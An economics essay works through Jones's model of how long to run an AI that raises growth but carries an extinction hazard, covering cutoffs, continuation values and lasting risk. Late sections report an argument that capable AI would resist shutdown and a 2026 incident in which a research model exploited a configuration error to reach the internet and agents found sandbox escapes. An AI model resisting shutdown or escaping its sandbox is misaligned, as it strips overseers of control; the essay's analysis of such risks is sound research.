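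Combining the economists' low growth rates with the highest proposed hazards would be premature because, as Jones observes, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence. A system too limited to raise growth above 4 percent might also be unable to kill everyone. Moll and Imas confine their argument to the next 10 to 15 years, and the more dangerous and productive systems might come later. The ratio g/δ could therefore stay roughly the same while g and δ both change a great deal. But hazard could also rise well before growth does, if an AI could design a deadly virus long before it could speed up construction or care for the elderly.

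### Turning expert estimates into hazards

Jones (2025) cites a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about existential risk. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent. The yearly hazard these figures imply depends on the period they cover.

If an AI carries a 10 percent risk over ten years of use, or about 1 percent a year, it is worth starting at 10 percent growth but not at 5 percent. If the same risk is spread over a century, the yearly hazard is a tenth as large, and the AI is worth starting at any growth rate above 0.63 percent. The period also affects how long to run the AI. At 10 percent growth, a planner with logarithmic utility would run it for 35 years in the first case and 889 in the second, while a planner with γ = 2 would run it for 4 and 26 years. Lowering the ten-year risk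 to 5 percent reduces the hazard to 0.51 percent a year, which makes the AI worth starting at 5 percent growth but not at 3 percent.

Another weakness of the conversion is that someone who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction is predicting what will happen, including how governments and companies will respond to danger. A researcher who expects the world to shut down dangerous systems early could give a low total while believing that each year of use would be very risky. Using that total to decide when to shut the systems down would mistake the expected shutdown for evidence that the AI is safe. To supply the model's hazard, survey respondents would have to estimate the risk of each additional year of use, assuming that nobody stops the AI.

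### The objection that the hazards are invented

Jones concedes that he invented his hazard, so critics can fairly object that a stopping date calculated from it has no authority. But he argues in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that not knowing the exact risk doesn't justify inaction, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify economically large measures.

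That argument works better for safety spending than for run length. Many different risk estimates support spending more on safety, although optimal spending was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations. For run length, raising the hazard from 1 percent to 2 percent changes the answer from running the AI to never starting it, and no survey can yet distinguish between those two hazards.

The formula for expected welfare gives the loss from such a mistake. Suppose society believes the hazard is 1 percent and runs the AI for the recommended time, but the true hazard is 2 percent. With logarithmic utility, expected welfare falls from 6 to 4.5. With γ = 2, the planned run is so short that welfare falls only to 5.8. Society could also make the opposite mistake and refuse the AI because it believes the hazard is 2 percent when it is really 1 percent. It would then forgo a gain of 0.7 with logarithmic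 utility and about 0.08 with γ = 2. In both cases, running the AI by mistake reduces welfare by more than twice the gain lost by refusing it by mistake. A society that gave the two hazards equal odds and had to commit itself before learning more would therefore do better to refuse the AI than to follow the plan for a 1 percent hazard.

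## Running for a while compared with all-or-nothing adoption

Debates about AI often start from the question of whether humanity should build it at all, given some probability that it kills everyone. Society either accepts the whole risk or refuses AI for good. This is a simpler choice than the one in Jones's basic model, where society decides whether one more year of use is worth one more year's risk. The two questions can have different answers. A long programme may be worth its total risk even though its later years do more harm than good, and one that is too dangerous as a whole may still be worth running for its first few years.

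### Jones's cutoff for a single gamble

Jones's second model offers only the package. Society either adopts the AI permanently, in which case growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year for ever, or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk D that everyone dies immediately. (Jones reuses the symbol δ for this risk, although it is a total and not a yearly rate.) If W stands for the welfare of all future years added together, the planner adopts the AI when (1 − D) × W(with AI) is greater than W(without AI). The highest acceptable risk is therefore

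D* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI).

Jones notes that an advantage of this approach is not needing an estimate of the yearly hazard. Readers can compare the cutoff with their own estimate of the total risk.

To calculate W, Jones gives each future year 2 percent less weight than the one before. Half of this discount is impatience, net of the births that add people to the future, and half is an ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, an average American's welfare is 6 today and 6 + gt after t years of growth at rate g. Discounted at rate r, welfare over all future years adds up to 6/r + g/r². With r at 2 percent, that is 350 without the AI and 550 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 350/550, or 36 percent. Jones's formula requires a curvature γ above 1, so he uses 1.01 and gets 35 percent.

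With γ = 2, welfare after t years is 7 − exp(−gt), and the sum is 350 − 1/(0.02 + g). The sum is 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent. With γ = 3, the cutoff is 1.9 percent. Growing five times as fast adds little because welfare has a ceiling, and people already approach it with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

Even unlimited wealth on the first day would not raise these cutoffs much. For such a singularity, with ordinary growth of g0, Jones derives

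D* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v(c0)) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g0/r).

With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7, the share of the highest possible welfare that an average American still lacks. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth would close half of that gap, averaged over the discounted future. The planner accepts a risk of up to 1/14, or 7.1 percent, for infinite consumption. With γ = 3 the cutoff is 2.6 percent, while at γ = 1.01 it is 93 percent. (If the AI also halved the death rate, the cutoffs for γ of 2 and 3 would be between 25 and 31 percent.)

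### The same programme judged both ways

In the basic model, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a run can be better than refusing AI and still be much too long. With γ = 2, the best run lasts 4.5 years. An eight-year run carries a total risk of 7.7 percent but still gives expected welfare of 6.05, compared with 6 for refusing. Its last three and a half years, however, reduce the gains made earlier. By the eighth year people consume about $89,000 each and value a year of life at 14.6 times that. Another year of AI would add $8,900 to what each person can spend in every future year, at an expected cost of about $13,000.

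Those gains run out after ten years, when expected welfare is back at 6. With logarithmic utility, the best run is 40 years and the gains last for about 95. After 95 years, consumption has multiplied by 13,000, but the chance that humanity has survived is only 39 percent. With γ = 3, the best run is 2.4 years and the gains last for 5.3.

In each case, the break-even run is a little more than twice as long as the best one. The net benefit of another year starts out positive and falls fairly steadily, reaching zero at the best run length. Each further year brings a net loss, and these losses take roughly as long again to cancel the earlier gains. Someone who approved any run that was better than refusing the AI could therefore run it for twice as long as they should.

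### Why the cutoffs resemble the risks of the best run

The cutoffs in Jones's second model (35, 4.9 and 1.9 percent) are close to the cumulative risks that the planner in his first model accepts (33, 4.4 and 2.4 percent). Jones takes the second model as confirming the first. It does confirm that curvature matters enormously, but the numbers match this closely partly by accident.

Jones's cutoff is the risk at which a planner gains nothing by accepting the gamble. It should therefore be compared with the total risk of the break-even run in the basic model, rather than with the risk of the best run, which gets as much out of the AI as possible. The break-even run's total risk is about twice that of the best run.

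| Curvature γ | Risk of the best run | Risk of the break-even run | Jones's cutoff | Cutoff if there were no growth without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the cutoffs) | 33% | 61% | 35% | 44% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The last column shows Jones's second model with ordinary growth set to zero, as in the basic model, instead of 2 percent. With zero growth, the cutoffs for γ of 2 and 3 are above even the break-even risks. Growth of 2 percent makes the alternative to AI much better, which lowers the cutoffs to roughly the level of the best run.

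The basic model also assumes that all the new wealth arrives at once, so the discount rate has no effect. In the second model, the wealth builds up over decades, so its value depends on how much the planner discounts the future. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate r from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the cutoff from 36 to 50 percent, and raising it to 4 percent lowers the cutoff to 24 percent. In the basic model, the best run carries a 33 percent risk at all three rates.

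The two sets of figures also diverge when the hazard changes, because the second model contains no yearly hazard. Suppose a government with γ = 2 ran the AI until the cumulative risk reached the 4.9 percent cutoff. At a yearly hazard of 1 percent, it would stop after 5 years, close to the ideal 4.5. At 0.1 percent, it would run the AI for 50 years instead of the ideal 27. At 2 percent, it would run the AI for two and a half years, although the ideal is not to run it at all.

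Jones has mixed the two sets of figures. In slides from August 2025, he poses his Oppenheimer Question as a one-time gamble and says a planner with logarithmic utility would take a 33 percent risk. That is the cumulative risk of the 40-year run; his model of the one-time gamble gives 35 percent. The difference hardly matters at logarithmic utility, but the slides also put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, while his paper gives 4.9 percent for γ = 2. A planner with γ = 2 who thought the risk was 3 percent would therefore refuse the AI using the slides' cutoff but adopt it using the paper's.

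### What the ability to stop is worth

If the only AI on offer is a hundred-year programme with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a planner with logarithmic utility narrowly refuses it. The survivors' welfare of 16, multiplied by a 37 percent chance of survival, gives an expected welfare of 5.89. For a planner with γ = 2, expected welfare would be only 2.58. If both planners could stop the same AI whenever they liked, expected welfare would be 6.70 for the first and 6.08 for the second.

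These gains are easier to grasp as amounts of consumption. For the planner with γ = 2, a welfare of 6.08 is as good as a safe and permanent rise in consumption of x, where

7 − 1/(1 + x) = 6.08.

This gives an x of about 9 percent. Being able to stop the AI is worth as much as permanently raising an average American's consumption from $40,000 to $43,600 without risk. At the ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year, consumption rises that much in a little over four years. With logarithmic utility, the equation is 6 + ln(1 + x) = 6.70, and the ability to stop is worth a doubling of consumption. With γ = 3, it is worth a 4.7 percent increase.

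These are upper limits for a planner who is free to refuse the programme. If the programme were set to last 4.5 years, a planner with γ = 2 would gain nothing from the right to stop it earlier or later. But if society had already committed to the full hundred years, that right would be worth far more than 9 percent. For that planner, being locked into the full programme is as bad as a permanent cut in consumption from $40,000 to about $9,000.

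The planner knows the hazard from the start and could commit on the first day to stopping after 4.5 years, so none of the value of being able to stop comes from learning. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by contrast, restraint today is valuable because it preserves the option to halt later if society discovers that the technology is too dangerous. A planner who expected such discoveries would value the ability to stop more than these figures suggest.

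Short licences can achieve much the same result as a right to stop. Suppose a regulator can only approve or reject licences that last five years. With γ = 2, the first licence raises expected welfare from 6 to 6.08. A second would lower the survivors' welfare from 6.39 to an expected 6.31, so the regulator rejects it, and the AI runs for five years. A regulator with logarithmic utility approves eight licences and rejects the ninth, so the AI stops after 40 years. If each licence lasted twenty years, however, the regulator with γ = 2 would reject the first one and lose the whole benefit.

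The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, considers a society that applies Jones's cutoff at several turning points. If it recalculates the cutoff each time, splitting the decision does not lead it to accept more total risk. With γ = 2, a society that had just survived a 4.9 percent risk for 10 percent growth would accept a further risk of at most 2.4 percent for a singularity. Together, these come to 7.1 percent, the same as the cutoff for going straight to the singularity. But if it accepted a 4.9 percent risk every time, it would have only about a 50 percent chance of surviving fourteen such risks.

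### When run length stops mattering

If the danger lies entirely in switching the AI on, the choice of how long to run it becomes a single gamble. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but can add many years of life if it succeeds. His simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. There is no reason to switch the AI off after a successful launch, so in later versions of the model the choice is when to launch. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence might arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He expects his main considerations to carry over, but gradual deployment would also give society repeated chances to stop.

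Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating an AI, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. If only training were dangerous, society could use its existing AI for as long as it liked, and would have to weigh the risk again each time it considered training a stronger one.

Some of the danger could come from launching the AI and some from each year of use. Adding a one-time launch risk to the basic model does not change the best run length, because those who survive the launch face the same choice as before, but it makes the planner less willing to start. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner with γ = 2 would launch the AI only if the launch risk were below 1.4 percent, because a greater risk would outweigh the small gain from the 4.5-year run. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 10.5 percent.

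How long the AI runs also hardly matters if the benefit arrives all at once. If an AI multiplied consumption by 55 in its first week and added nothing afterwards, society would have no reason to run it for a second. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the first week would carry a risk of about 0.02 percent, and society would only have to decide whether to accept that risk. Jones's singularity is the extreme version of this case, although the one-time risk in his model could be of any size.

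Finally, the planner may face an all-or-nothing choice because nobody can switch the AI off once it is running. If the hazard is constant, extinction is then certain eventually. For any γ of 1 or more, the planner in the basic model refuses such an AI, however small the hazard. Growiec and Prettner point out that if the planner discounts the future, early enough gains may outweigh even certain extinction later.

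Even if nobody can stop an AI, the danger from it might end, for instance if researchers learned to control it within ten years. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the total risk of adopting it would then be 9.5 percent. If adoption led to 10 percent growth for ever, as in Jones's second model, a planner with near-logarithmic utility would accept that risk, because it is well below the 35 percent cutoff. A planner with γ = 2 would refuse, because the risk is almost twice that planner's cutoff of 4.9 percent.

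## Risk and growth that unfold over time, and what remains after the halt

In the basic model, a planner who chooses a forty-year run takes on all the risk and receives all the wealth on the first day. In reality, people would grow richer over the forty years, and each year's risk would fall only on those who had survived the previous years. Spreading risk and wealth over time is easy to model. Choosing what to assume about life after society switches the AI off is harder, and that assumption affects the best run length much more than the timing of risk and wealth does.

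### The dynamic problem

While the AI runs, consumption t years from now is c(t) = c0 × exp(gt). The planner marks down the welfare of that year twice, by exp(−δt) because humanity may not be alive to enjoy it and by exp(−ρt) because it lies in the future. Its weight is therefore exp(−(ρ+δ)t). If humanity survives until the halt, the planner also receives the continuation value V(c), which is the expected welfare from the halt onwards when consumption has reached c. Leaving out population, which multiplies everything equally, expected welfare is

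W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ exp(−(ρ+δ)t) × u(c(t)) dt + exp(−(ρ+δ)T) × V(c(T)).

Now suppose the planner postpones the halt slightly. People enjoy u(c) for a little longer with the AI on. The continuation value comes later and is less likely to come at all, which costs (ρ+δ) × V(c) per year of delay. But consumption at the halt is higher, which adds g × c × V′(c). At the best date these effects cancel:

u(c) − (ρ+δ)V(c) + g·c·V′(c) = 0.

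As in the basic model, this is the best date only if the left side is positive before it and negative after it.

To recover the basic model's assumption about the aftermath, let consumption stay flat for ever once the AI is off. Then V(c) = u(c)/ρ, and the condition reduces to g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), or

v(c*) = g/δ.

This is the same rule as before, so it gives the same run lengths.

The discount rate still does not affect the stopping date, even though people bear much of the risk before they have most of the wealth. When the planner decides whether to run the AI for another year, the earlier years are over. The extra year endangers every future year and raises consumption in those same years, so discounting shrinks the expected loss and the gain equally.

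The discount rate does change the value of the whole programme. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate, the 40-year run raises expected welfare by 9 percent over refusing the AI, compared with 12 percent when all the risk and growth arrive at once. With a 4 percent discount rate, the gain from the 40-year run is 8 percent.

As in the basic model, planners who reconsider later keep to the original plan, because the condition contains neither the date nor the risk already survived.

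### When ordinary growth resumes

The assumption that consumption stays flat after the halt is the weakest here, because it leaves out ordinary growth. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year after the halt and lets the risk build up over time. In the case where these changes mattered most, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer used the AI at all.

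Houlden's 37 years is the basic model's answer for 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard when γ is 1.01, which he used to stand in for logarithmic utility. He found the new run lengths numerically, but the general condition explains them. In the world after the halt, ρ × V(c) equals u(c) + g0 × c × V′(c), meaning that a year's return on the future consists of that year's welfare plus the improvement from ordinary growth g0. Using this to replace u(c) in the general condition gives

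(g − g0)·c·V′(c) = δ·V(c).

The left side is what another year of AI adds beyond ordinary growth. The right side is the expected loss from extinction, which now includes all the ordinary growth that humanity would have enjoyed later.

With logarithmic utility, V(c) = u(c)/ρ + g0/ρ², where the second term is the value of that later growth. The rule becomes

v(c*) = (g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ.

Take 10 percent growth with the AI, 2 percent without it, a 1 percent hazard and a 2 percent discount rate. The first term is 8 and the second is 1, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth 7 years of consumption instead of 10. It starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year, so the run lasts 10 years instead of 40 and carries a total risk of 9.5 percent. (Houlden's 15 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 5 percent.)

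With γ = 2, the planner doesn't run the AI at all. The formula Jones uses for welfare under steady growth gives V(c) = 7/ρ − 1/(c × (ρ + g0)). When today's consumption is 1, the future is worth 325, so a 1 percent hazard lowers expected welfare by 3.25 a year. A year of AI adds 8 percent to consumption beyond ordinary growth, which raises welfare by only 2. Each extra percent would be worth twice as much if consumption stayed flat after the halt, because people who will get richer anyway benefit less from a head start.

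Curvature now affects whether to start, which it didn't in the basic model. In that model, an AI with a 1 percent hazard had to bring more than 6 percent growth to be worth starting. With ordinary growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, the same AI now has to bring more than 9 percent for a planner with logarithmic utility and more than 15 percent if γ is 2. Jones's 10 percent is just above the first threshold and below the second.

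Ordinary growth matters less when growth under the AI is much faster. With 30 percent growth under the AI, a 1 percent hazard and logarithmic utility, ordinary growth shortens the run only from 80 years to 70. Houlden also finds modest effects in his fast-growth cases.

The ten-year run raises expected welfare by only 0.6 percent over refusing the AI, which is equivalent to a safe, permanent 4.6 percent rise in consumption. Ordinary growth would bring that rise in a little over two years. Running the AI for 40 years, which is optimal in the basic model, would leave people about 2 percent worse off than refusing it. The basic model's one-in-three gamble therefore depends on stagnation as well as logarithmic utility.

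### Why the discount rate now matters

After ten years of 10 percent growth, people consume as much as they would have after fifty years of ordinary growth, so the AI has put them forty years ahead. Extinction eliminates all future years, including the distant ones when people would be very rich even without AI. A patient planner gives those distant years more weight, and so has less reason to risk extinction to get rich sooner.

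The table shows the effect for 10 percent growth with the AI and 2 percent without it. Houlden cites official discount rates of 2 percent in the United States and 3.5 percent in the United Kingdom.

| Discount rate | Best run at a 1% hazard, γ = 1 | Highest hazard worth starting, γ = 1 | Highest hazard worth starting, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.00% a year | 0.40% a year |
| 2% | 10 years | 1.14% a year | 0.62% a year |
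| 3.5% | 14 years | 1.22% a year | 0.80% a year |
| 5% | 16 years | 1.25% a year | 0.91% a year |

In the basic model, the limit was 1.67 percent in every case. Ordinary growth lowers it by at least a quarter, and by about three quarters for a patient planner with γ = 2. Such a planner will still use a safer AI, but for less time. With γ = 2, a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent, the best run is 1.9 years, compared with 11 years in the basic model.

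Planners may also depart from their own plans. The British discount rate of 3.5 percent applies to the first 30 years of a project, and a government might well use a lower rate for later years. If it plans a halt for a distant date, it discounts the years after that date at the low rate, which favours stopping early. But when the date arrives, those years are close, so the government discounts them at the high rate and continuing looks better than it did when it made the plan. To keep to its original date, such a government would have to bind itself in advance.

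### Danger that outlasts the halt

In the economic models discussed so far, halting the AI removes the hazard completely. Gan doubts that a pause in AI development would do the same. A pause prevents the danger of training stronger AI models while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous for as long as people use them. Even if everybody stopped using AI, copies might survive, or someone might rebuild it from the published research.

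Suppose that a hazard r remains for ever after the halt, and that consumption then stays flat. The continuation value is u(c)/(ρ + r), because the lasting hazard works like extra discounting, and the general condition gives

v(c*) = g/(δ − r).

Humanity bears the risk r whether or not it halts the AI, so only the avoidable part of the hazard, δ − r, affects the decision to halt. If r equals δ, halting does not reduce the risk, and the planner never halts.

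This remaining risk can reverse the planner's decision once the AI exists. At 10 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, a planner in the basic model never starts. But suppose someone has built the AI anyway, and switching it off would lower the hazard only to 1 percent. The ratio g/(δ − r) is then 10. A planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years, and one with γ = 2 would run it for 4.5 years.

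A person could consistently oppose building an AI and, once it exists, oppose switching it off immediately. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate, expected welfare is 300 if nobody ever builds the AI. If somebody builds it and switches it off at once, welfare is 200, because the lasting hazard destroys a third of the future's expected value. Running the AI for 40 years raises welfare to 217, so building it is a serious mistake, but using it recovers a little of the loss.

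It also means that creating a lasting danger provides an argument for continuing to run the AI. A company that wanted to keep its AI in use could correctly say that much of the harm was already done. The strength of this argument depends on the estimate of r, which the company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Houlden notes that a steady yearly risk of extinction from causes unrelated to AI has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Nuclear war, for example, threatens people whether or not anyone builds the AI, so it doesn't count against building it the way a hazard left behind by the AI does.

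Ordinary growth and a lasting hazard can also occur together. With logarithmic utility, the rule is then

v(c*) = (g − g0)/(δ − r) − g0/(ρ + r).

In the example where the hazard is 2 percent and half of it remains, 2 percent growth after the halt cuts the remaining run from 40 years to 13. If γ is 2, the planner switches the AI off at once.

### Gains that disappear with the AI

In the basic model, people also keep everything they have gained after the AI is stopped. That is reasonable for a vaccine or a bridge that an AI helped to design. But if AI systems run the factories and provide the medical care, switching them off also ends that output.

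In the extreme case, consumption falls back to today's level at the halt and stays there. The continuation value is then u(c0)/ρ no matter how rich people have become, so V′(c) is zero, and the left side of the general condition becomes

u(c) − (1 + δ/ρ) × u(c0).

This is negative on the first day and rises as consumption grows. If it ever reaches zero, that is the worst time to stop. A short run risks extinction for a brief period of slightly higher consumption, and people lose that entire gain when the AI stops. The only sensible choices are to refuse the AI or to run it forever.

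At 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and a 2 percent discount rate, refusing the AI is again worth 300. With logarithmic utility, running it for ten years is worth 278, and running it for thirty years, the worst possible length, is worth 266. Running it forever is worth 311, so the planner chooses certain extinction, after an average of 100 years, over keeping today's living standards. The planner makes this choice at any discount rate above 1.5 percent and refuses the AI at lower rates.

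With γ = 2, running the AI forever is worth only 226, and the planner refuses to do it. The same planner would immediately switch off an AI that was already running, however rich people had become. Even infinite consumption is only a sixth better than today's, while a permanent 1 percent hazard removes a third of the future's value at this discount rate.

That conclusion assumes people can return to today's living standards. Growiec and Prettner describe a world in which AI has replaced human-made machines with factories and computers that only it can operate or maintain. If the AI then stopped working, people would have to rebuild with their own labour and might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. For the planner with γ = 2, a very rich society would do better to keep the AI, despite its 1 percent hazard, if a halt would permanently leave the average person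 with less than about $17,000 a year.

A halt might take away a fixed share of consumption, rather than none or all of it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this case by letting households veto AI development, but if they do, they permanently lose a fraction of their consumption. This loss represents the economic damage from the intense government intervention needed to stop AI progress.

If halting an AI that is already running permanently lowers consumption, the planner waits longer to stop it in order to put off the loss. A 10 percent loss lengthens the run from 40 to 43 years with logarithmic utility, and from 4.5 to 5.8 years with γ = 2. If the loss is 20 percent, the planner with γ = 2 refuses to start an AI, but would run an existing one for about seven years before stopping it.

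The table compares these assumptions for 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and a 2 percent discount rate.

| After the halt | Best run, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard, consumption stays flat | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| No hazard, 2% growth resumes | 10 years | Never start; halt at once if it is already running |
| No hazard, 10% of consumption lost | 43 years | 5.8 years |
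| Half the hazard remains, consumption stays flat | 140 years | Never start; run for 11 years if it already exists |
| No hazard, all gains lost | For ever | Never start; halt at once if it is already running |

A hazard that persists after the halt and a costly halt both make the AI less attractive to start and harder to give up. Society should therefore find out what a halt would involve before starting the AI, because afterwards the same facts become reasons to continue. Ordinary growth, by contrast, makes a halt more attractive, so it favours both refusing the AI and stopping it early.

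### If the off switch might fail

The planner may not know whether a halt will work. Suppose society tries once to switch the AI off. Consumption stays flat if the attempt succeeds, but if it fails, the AI runs forever with the same growth and hazard.

The best date for the attempt is still when v(c) reaches g/δ, because the date matters only if the switch works. If it fails, the AI runs forever whichever date the planner picks. But the chance of failure strongly affects whether to start the AI. With γ = 2, an AI with a working switch is worth 304, one that nobody can stop is worth 226, and refusing is worth 300, so the planner needs to be about 95 percent sure that the switch will work. The planner with logarithmic utility, for whom even an unstoppable AI is worth 311, would start without a switch.

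The 95 percent figure comes from one set of assumptions, but the reason for it applies more broadly. When utility has a ceiling, a well-timed run gains so little that a modest chance of being unable to stop the AI cancels the gain. Evidence about whether anyone can halt an AI therefore matters as much to cautious planners as evidence about how fast it would make the economy grow.

### Whether anyone could halt it

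Jones sets aside the question of how society could shut AI down, though he calls it important. One difficulty is that, as Growiec and Prettner point out, people can copy digital code perfectly and at no cost, and run it on whatever hardware is available. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), it can't recall the copies. A government could still shut down large data centres, which would limit how many copies ran and how fast. So a halt might remove most but not all of the hazard from published models, and r would be positive.

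Growiec and Prettner expect dependence on AI to grow for ordinary commercial reasons. Firms would hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and firms that would rather keep people in charge would follow because their competitors had. Growiec and Prettner also argue that a sufficiently capable AI with control over important decisions would not let anyone switch it off, because almost any goal is easier to pursue while still running. For these reasons they treat an AI takeover as irreversible. The argument about shutdown is a prediction about systems far more powerful than today's. The commercial argument doesn't depend on such systems, since companies already adopt software that would be very expensive to remove.

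In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted on October 1. It resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and internal use of its frontier models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then tightened security and barred internet access.

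The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced work quickly when it chooses to. It's weaker evidence that people could contain an AI that was trying to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and found no easy route for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. But this is OpenAI's account of its own defences, and two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

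The pause was also very different from the halt in Jones's model. It lasted 11 days, and at a hazard of 1 percent a year, even a complete shutdown of that length would avoid only a 0.03 percent chance of extinction. It interrupted training, evaluation and the company's internal use of its newest models, so it did not test whether customers would give up the AI they already rely on. In the model, a planner permanently ends all use of the AI while it is raising everyone's income by 10 percent a year.

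Some proposals for longer pauses would deliberately let people keep using existing models. Gan examines one from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under this proposal, companies would temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and devote all their computing power to serving customers. People would then use the existing models more than before the pause, and any danger from using them would continue.

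## Whether the danger comes from time, speed or progress

In Jones's basic model, halving both the growth rate and the hazard doubles the run but leaves the total risk unchanged, and people end up equally rich. To see why, measure the run by how far consumption rises instead of by the calendar. Consumption takes ln(c/c0)/g years to rise from c0 to c, so the chance of surviving that long is

S = exp(−(δ/g) × ln(c/c0)).

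The growth rate and the hazard appear only as the ratio δ/g, which is the risk humanity takes for each unit of growth.

This comparison assumes that an AI half as fast is also half as dangerous per year. We can't test this assumption with Jones's model, because its AI has only one speed.

### State risk and transition risk

Operating an AI carries a state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of technology, while training a stronger one carries a transition risk, which comes with each advance to a new level. Gan, who credits the distinction to Bostrom, compares the two to mountaineering, where a climber faces one risk for each day spent at high altitude and another for each stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly adds days at altitude but leaves the route the same length.

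For example, the planner with γ = 2 stops when consumption reaches 1.57 times today's level, which takes 4.5 years at 10 percent growth and 9 years at 5 percent. The table shows the total risk up to that point under three assumptions about the hazard, each of which sets it at 1 percent a year when growth is 10 percent.

| What the yearly hazard depends on | Hazard at 5% growth | Total risk at 10% growth | Total risk at 5% growth |
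|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Progress (proportional to growth) | 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Speed (proportional to growth squared) | 0.25% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

If the hazard at any moment is proportional to g^θ, where g is the growth rate, the cumulative hazard of reaching a given level of consumption is proportional to g^(θ−1). Slower growth therefore reduces the cumulative hazard only if θ is above 1, meaning that the hazard rises more than in proportion to the growth rate. If θ is below 1, slower growth increases the cumulative hazard.

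### Jones's earlier work on speed limits

Jones studied the choice of speed well before he wrote about AI. Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, an early draft of the article he published in 2016, compares an economy to a driver who can go slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. People in the model live for two periods. Each generation, when young, chooses how much the economy will grow over its lifetime, and faster growth kills more people. If k is the hazard per unit of growth, a generation that starts with consumption c0 chooses g to maximise

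u(c0) + exp(−kg) × u(c0 × (1 + g)).

The next generation starts from the consumption level that the last one reached. Setting the derivative to zero and using v for the value of a year of life, as before, gives

(1 + g) × v(c) = 1/k.

When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so each generation has to choose less growth than the one before. Growth falls to zero at the consumption level where v(c*) = 1/k. Since k is the hazard per unit of growth, 1/k is the same quantity as g/δ in the AI model. The formula for c* is therefore the one Jones later used for the point at which to halt the AI.

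Suppose each 10 percent of growth carries a 1 percent hazard, so that k is 0.1. With γ = 2 and today's v of 6, the first generation chooses 27 percent growth over its lifetime, the second 12 percent, the third 5.5 percent and the fourth 2.6 percent. Consumption approaches 1.57 times today's level, and the total risk across all generations is about 4.8 percent.

The deaths in this model can be either a share of each generation or a chance that everyone dies. The difference matters most when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, k = 0.1 and no constant in the utility function, consumption grows fivefold every generation. If the deaths are a share of each generation, people live shorter lives than they could. If the risk is extinction, humanity keeps getting richer until it dies out, which is certain to happen eventually.

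*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) replaces the smooth choice of speed with a game of Russian roulette, in which each generation either does research or stops. Research raises consumption by a fixed percentage if it succeeds but has a small probability π of killing the researchers. Society grows at full speed until it is rich enough, then stops. If success brings 10 percent growth and π is 1 percent, research is worthwhile until v reaches about 9.9, almost the same as the limit of 10 in the AI model.

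In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2011) calls the prediction that growth ends completely "somewhat fragile" and considers the slowdown more robust. All three drafts also contain a more detailed model in which scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. In this model, as people get richer, scientists put more of their effort into saving lives. Consumption growth might slow from 4 percent to 1 percent, for example, but it never ends.

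### When to slow down and when to stop

A planner who controls the AI's speed can choose between running it at full speed until a halt and slowing it down gradually. To find the better policy, let V(c) be the expected welfare of the whole future once consumption has reached c. The best speed at each moment is the g that maximises

g × c × V′(c) − δ(g) × V(c),

where the first term is the gain from growth and the second is the expected loss from extinction.

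If the hazard is proportional to speed, δ(g) equals k × g, and the expression becomes g × [c × V′(c) − k × V(c)]. The planner runs the AI at top speed while the bracket is positive and halts it once the bracket turns negative. Slowing down before then would only delay the benefits, because each step of progress carries the same risk however long it takes.

If the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the planner slows down gradually. Suppose the hazard equals the square of the growth rate, which again gives 1 percent a year at 10 percent growth. The best growth rate is then c × V′(c) / (2 × V(c)), which falls as people get richer. In a numerical solution with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, growth starts at 3.5 percent a year. It slows to 2.1 percent by the time consumption has doubled, after about 26 years, and to 1.2 percent by the time consumption has quadrupled. Growth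 never reaches zero, because the hazard becomes tiny at low speeds, only 0.01 percent a year at 1 percent growth.

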